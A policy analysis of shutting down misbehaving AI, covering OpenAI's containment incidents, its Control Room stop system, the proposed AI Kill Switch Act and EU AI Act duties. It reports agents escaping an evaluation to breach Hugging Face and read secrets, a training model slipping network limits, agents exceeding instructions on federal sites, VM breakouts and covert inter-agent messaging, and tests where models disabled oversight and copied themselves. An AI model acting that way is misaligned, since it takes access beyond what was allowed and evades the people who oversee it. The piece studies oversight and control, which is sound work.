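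On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert at 12:03 and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of the underlying machines. A pause thirty minutes after the alert would have come before both. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has tested that claim, and the earlier page would have helped only if the team had acted on it.

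OpenAI planned a system that would end an evaluation automatically if staff did not respond to a page within a short time. It also promised to settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a return to work. The power to approve a return to work deserves as much attention as the others, because the damaging decision in early July was to resume the evaluations on the 7th. In its report, OpenAI does not name whoever approved that decision.

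The company assigned oversight of the changes to two existing bodies, neither of which replaces a named person who can stop a run at any hour. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises safety and security.

### The automatic stop that failed in September

On 20 September, an internal research model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

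| Event or rule | Time from alert to stop |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff did not stop the run |
| 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes until responders began stopping runs |
| August rule | 30 minutes, unless staff can show that the alarm is false |
| 20 September | About two and a half hours |

Detection had improved greatly since July, and a person had seen the alert, but the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed. The person may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked. Operators who rely on an automatic stop should confirm that the machines have stopped, and practice stopping them manually.

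OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, called it the second halt in three months. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to need more pauses. It had just disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer, apparently without obtaining non-public information.

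OpenAI also decided not to continue training the model involved in the September incident. TechSpot reported that a new training run would replace it, with changes meant to improve the model's behaviour. In the first rebuild, in July, OpenAI had instead replaced the server and kept the weights.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* describes the replacement, an offline imitation of the web with copied pages, a search index and a message board. Agents can practise searching and cooperating there without reaching anyone else's systems. OpenAI gave up live browsing even though it helps to improve agents' abilities.

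OpenAI did not claim that the new environment was escape-proof. In separate experiments, it told agents to break out of their lightweight virtual machines, and they succeeded. In another experiment, two agents exchanged information without a network connection or shared file, and OpenAI updated its monitoring to detect the method.

### Control Room

In November OpenAI announced a central stopping system called Control Room. CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) describes how it works:

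1. Every research job has its own identification number.
2. The software that runs the model asks Control Room for permission to process the job's requests.
3. If a monitor detects a problem, it sends Control Room an order to stop that job.
4. Control Room marks the job as stopped and refuses further requests, so the model produces nothing more for it.

The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. Checking permissions again for every request would be too slow at OpenAI's volume of traffic, though the company says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

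Control Room works on a similar principle to Petrie's chip licences, but it is much faster and can stop one job without stopping the others. Its weakness is that it works only on systems that request its permission, whereas a chip would enforce its licence wherever it was. OpenAI says it continually checks for models running outside the system.

If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the software blocks all requests until Control Room recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models and that OpenAI would soon extend it to the rest. An outage could halt much legitimate research, but it would not damage the hardware or the saved checkpoints. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the job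 is safe enough to run.

CNews repeated a question from The Register, a technology news site, about how much damage an agent could do in the 35 seconds Control Room needs to act on an alert. On the September figures, most of the delay would come earlier, because the monitors took up to 15 minutes to raise the alert. If the monitor had been able to stop the run directly, the model would have been active for about 15 minutes after the problem began, instead of more than two and a half hours. An agent can still message an outside chatbot in a few seconds, and stopping the job afterwards does not recall the message.

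## Who may order a shutdown and what must be preserved: American and European law

OpenAI built Control Room voluntarily. No US federal law requires an AI developer to be able to shut down its models. The main proposal to change this is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to maintain a shutdown capability and allow the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to order them to use it. The bill had not become law by early December. The European Union has already passed a law, the AI Act, that requires high-risk systems to have a stop function, but this requirement does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

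The details below come from a draft of the American bill that Lieu's office published. The draft is dated ten days before he introduced the bill, so the wording may have changed, but press accounts of the introduced text give the same thresholds and penalties.

### Which companies and incidents the bill covers

The bill would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates a covered AI system, meaning one whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices, or it operates a product that incorporates such a system.
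- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Personal, academic and non-commercial use would be exempt. DHS would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, so the thresholds could change.

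The revenue condition may leave a gap for new models. A model released in March 2027 earned nothing in 2026, so on a literal reading its developer would have no duties for that model until January 2028. CISA could close the gap by treating successive versions of a model as one technology.

DHS could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which is any of the following:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
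- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

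Only one of these triggers requires a minimum amount of harm. Read literally, the concealment trigger would cover an agent that hid a single harmless file from a monitor, although DHS would have to keep its order proportionate.

None of the triggers applies to red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke failures in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. The Turkish news agency Anadolu concluded that the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents left a test and broke into Hugging Face, would not necessarily have triggered the bill. The incident could also be read as falling outside this exemption, because Hugging Face's servers were not a controlled environment. But most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others.

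The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the exclusion was not a reaction to that incident. The sponsors presumably wanted developers to look for dangerous behaviour without risking a shutdown order each time they found some.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Ted Lieu's office, presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to a dispute over two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had restricted both models in June after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). But neither a dangerous capability nor a way around a safeguard is in itself a covered incident under the bill. In October Lieu said that people must be able to turn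 off a model with "capabilities you did not expect", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Under his draft, the developer would have the means to turn off such a model, but DHS could not order a shutdown until a covered incident had occurred.

### What DHS could order

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

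When CISA writes the detailed rules, it must consider a graduated set of measures: slowing the model down or giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the model, and shutting it down. It must also consider moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or to an earlier version of the model, but it could leave this measure out of the rules. OpenAI returned to an earlier version with GPT-4o. CISA must also consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

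An emergency order would proceed as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It preserves the model weights and telemetry, notifies users where it can, and confirms to the Secretary that it has complied.
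4. CISA verifies this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary reports to Congress.
5. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company may ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, within 60 days of its issue.

A company that used the full 48 hours could spend a week under a mistaken order before DHS had to respond. The draft also has no expiry date for orders and no test for when a system may run again. This is a serious omission because at OpenAI in July, the decision to resume did more damage than the decision to stop.

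Ordinary violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions, which include the duty to preserve weights and telemetry, up to $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, one day's maximum fine would equal about two weeks' revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay the fine and keep running. DHS could then refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

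### How the bill would apply to the 1,000 robots

No court or agency has interpreted the bill, so what follows is only a reading of the draft.

The warehouse would probably not be covered, because an owner that developed the model solely for its own robots does not offer it to anyone else. A company that rented out robots with their software might be offering its model to others, but at a hypothetical price of $10,000 per robot per year, it would need to rent out 50,000 robots to earn $500 million a year.

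If the robots used a large developer's model, the bill would cover the developer but not the warehouse. DHS could order the developer to stop serving the model, which would end the central planning, but the robots might keep driving on their own copies of the weights. The developer would have to notify the warehouse where practicable, but the warehouse would have no duty under the bill to stop the robots.

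None of the actions listed in the bill involves destroying hardware. DHS might still argue that it can order destruction, because an order "may include" the listed actions but is not limited to them, and because the definition of an AI system covers hardware that operates autonomously. The argument is weak, since every measure the bill mentions is reversible and destroying the only copy of the telemetry would conflict with the duty to preserve it.

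That duty begins when DHS issues an order. If the robots' operator were covered, the preservation clause would work roughly like this:

| Action | Before an order | After an order |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the robots | No breach | No breach |
| Copy the weights and telemetry, then reset | No breach | Probably no breach |
| Reset without copying | No breach | Breach if any required weights or telemetry are lost |
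| Burn out the robots with a surge | No breach | Breach if required weights or telemetry exist nowhere else |

An operator could therefore destroy or reset every robot an hour before the order without breaching this clause, but other laws might still apply. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a federal crime, even if the investigation has not yet begun, and a company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence. An operator who burnt out the robots because they were injuring people would have a much better defence than one who did it because inspectors were coming.

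Even after an order, the clause protects only part of the learned state. It does not mention the shared maps and notes in the warehouse's database, or the robots' adapted settings and volatile memory. The draft does not define telemetry, so a company might erase files like those OpenAI's agents left in a server's cache and claim to have complied. CISA could prevent this by adding stored memories and agent-written files to what the rules protect.

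### Arguments for and against the bill

Among supporters, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that escapes their control. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute pointed to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects developers with reliable controls to release products faster and win customers in markets where failures are costly.

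Lieu's office cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The figure is weak evidence of how many of those voters would also let DHS decide when a company must use it.

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the shutdown capability to a backdoor. In 1993, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access, and a year later researchers found a flaw that outsiders could exploit. The article concedes that the comparison has limits, since the Clipper Chip exposed private messages and a kill switch would threaten a service's availability.

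The comparison is weaker than that concession suggests, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, and the bill would give DHS no access to those servers. An intruder who took over the developer's stop command could cut off every bank or hospital that relied on the model, but the developer has to guard against that with or without the bill. The article's complaint about foreign customers is harder to answer. European governments already fear that the US government could switch off American technology, and a law that lets it order a shutdown would give them stronger grounds for that fear.

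According to the article, revenue and computing power are also poor measures of danger. The July incident supports this, because the unreleased research model had no customers and so no revenue.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubted that the government could use such a law to stop a cyber intrusion immediately (Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*). OpenAI's September incident supports his doubt. It unfolded within minutes, whereas the Secretary would have to consult two other officials about an incident that the company has 15 days to report. But the delay is a weakness of the emergency order more than of the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, which a company could use without waiting for anyone.

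Thierer also warned that companies might meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety, that American law does not bind Chinese developers, and that officials could abuse a switch over a technology people use to communicate. The draft's protections against abuse are the requirement of proportionality and, after the shutdown, a report to Congress and judicial review.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) pointed out that the government would still depend on private companies' cooperation. Even a willing developer could not stop downloaded copies of weights it had published. CISA would have to consider how weights are made available when it decides whom to cover, but the draft provides no way to stop those copies.

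### Where the bill stood in December 2026

On 26 November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it does not, he will have to reintroduce it. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that on 4 December lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final AI law should include.

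The bill's chances may improve in January. Democrats will control both chambers, Lieu will hold his party's fourth-highest post in the House, and some Republicans, including Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, also want a kill switch. But President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and could veto the bill.

Two rival bills would give the shutdown decision to somebody else. One of them, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill on 16 September and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

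The FRONTIER Act, a broader House bill on the most advanced models, would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover an unreleased research model and would not require an incident first, so the bill fits the July case better than Lieu's. However, officials would have to judge a danger before it materialised, when they have less evidence. If Congress passed both bills, it would need to decide which department leads, because two secretaries could otherwise give a company conflicting orders.

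### The European duties to stop, record and inform

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in fields such as employment and critical infrastructure, and AI built into certain regulated products.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A destructive surge would be a poor way to meet the safe-state requirement, because it could leave a car without brakes or make a robot drop its load on someone.

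Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if another law requires it. A warehouse that stored its logs only on its robots could lose them all in a power surge.

Article 73 applies after a serious incident, which means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report most incidents within 15 days. The limit is 10 days after a death, and two days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The first report may be incomplete.

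The provider must also investigate without delay, but its investigation may not alter the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes" until it has informed the authorities. This limit is wider than the American preservation clause because it begins with the incident rather than with an order, and it covers the whole system, including stored memories and settings.

A reset or a surge would alter the system in this sense. A provider could argue that an emergency reset is corrective action, not investigation, but Article 73 treats corrective action as part of the investigation, so the argument is uncertain. The safer course is to stop the robots, notify the authorities and then reset. The provider does not need their approval, so one message could be enough. The limit is addressed to providers, so a warehouse that merely bought its robots could reset them without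 breaching it. The warehouse would still have other duties, such as keeping logs.

Whether the robots count as high-risk depends on what their AI does. Software that only plans routes probably would not qualify, but software that detects people and stops the robot in time might, because it performs a safety function.

The EU postponed many of these duties in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The postponement covers both the stop function and the logs. The National Law Review includes machinery among the regulated products, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists it as a special case, so the manufacturer would have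 to check which rules govern the robots.

The starting date of Article 73 is less clear. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not change the Act's general starting date. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk now start on the later dates, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

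Chatbots and coding agents usually run on general-purpose models, for which the Act has separate rules. Under Article 55, developers of the models with the greatest potential for harm must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (European Commission draft guidance, 2025). Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. An incident like OpenAI's would fit these provisions better than Article 73.

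### Existing powers to destroy products and delete models

European regulators can already require a company to destroy a dangerous product. Regulation 2019/1020 governs market surveillance, the checks that national authorities make on goods sold in the EU, and the AI Act extends it to AI systems. Article 16 of the regulation lets authorities require corrective actions ranging from making the product comply with the rules, through warnings and recalls, to destroying it or "otherwise rendering it inoperable".

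Under the last phrase, an authority could choose a cheaper alternative to destruction, such as having technicians remove the processors from 1,000 unsafe robots and leave the motors, wheels and frames for reuse. The action must also be proportionate, so destruction would be hard to defend if a software correction removed the danger.

The regulation's procedure can work for a defective heater in shops across Europe, but it was not written for machines that are already misbehaving, and it is too slow for a fault that spreads through a fleet in minutes. An authority normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond before deciding. It may skip this step when health or safety makes the matter urgent, but it still has to identify the product, assess the risk and instruct the company.

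In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, developer of the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting photos from closed accounts. The company had used some customers' photos to develop its facial-recognition technology.

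The FTC made the order final that May. Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, along with the facial-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. It had 90 days to delete the models and had to confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so.

Like a reset, deletion removes learned state, but the FTC's order against Everalbum did not restore an earlier version. The order also had a different purpose, which was to deprive the company of something it had gained by deception. Nobody alleged that the models were out of control. Everalbum had begun using the photos years before the order, so this was not an emergency measure. In an emergency, a quick injunction would be more suitable than an order to delete. The FTC can ask a federal court for one to stop a practice while a case is pending.

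Deletion could also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act. If a model trained on illegally obtained data caused a covered incident, the FTC might want the weights deleted while DHS required the company to preserve them. A sensible arrangement would be to withdraw the model from use at once, keep one encrypted copy for investigators, and delete that copy when they finish.

### Company, regulator or court

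| | Speed | Information | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Minutes, if someone on duty has the authority | Direct access to the model, the logs and the staff | Loses revenue and may have to expose its own mistakes | Mostly internal, unless the law requires a report |
| Regulator | Three weeks in Cruise's case | Depends on the company and on tips from outsiders | Political pressure to act or to hold back | Formal orders, legislative oversight and judicial review |
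| Court | Hours or days for an emergency order, months or years for a full case | What the parties submit | Usually little | Written reasons and appeals |

Of the three, only a company can act within minutes, but it doesn't always do so. OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June, and Cruise's executives waited three weeks before grounding their cars. In both cases the company had more information than anyone else, and stopping would have been expensive.

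Regulators lose no revenue when a service stops, but they often learn of a danger late. The California DMV heard about the dragging from another agency. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models because of findings by Amazon's researchers. Mandatory reporting within 15 days would help regulators investigate an incident, but not decide whether to stop one that is still under way.

The Anthropic case also shows that a regulator's order can have a wider effect than intended. The department restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later in June. Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to suspend particular users. That might have avoided some of the disruption, but only if Anthropic could tell which users the order covered.

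Regulators may stop a harmless system because they fear blame, or spare a dangerous one because the government depends on it or wants the industry to grow. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to explain each order to Congress, but freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the non-public information that companies submit. Outsiders could therefore have trouble judging whether a shutdown had been necessary.

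Judges are more independent and must usually give reasons. A federal court can issue a temporary restraining order, normally for up to 14 days, without hearing the other side. But someone must first bring the court a case with evidence. In the VPNFilter investigation, nine months passed between the FBI's first visit to a router's owner and the seizure of the domain.

The time available should determine who decides. Someone on duty at the company needs the authority to isolate machines without asking executives who would lose money from the shutdown. A regulator is better placed to decide whether the machines may run again, because by then there is time to check the company's account. Destroying the robots or deleting the last copy of a model should normally require a court's approval, since the machines can stay isolated until the judge has heard both sides. If nobody can isolate them and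 people are in danger, the operator would have to act before a court could approve it and justify the decision afterwards.
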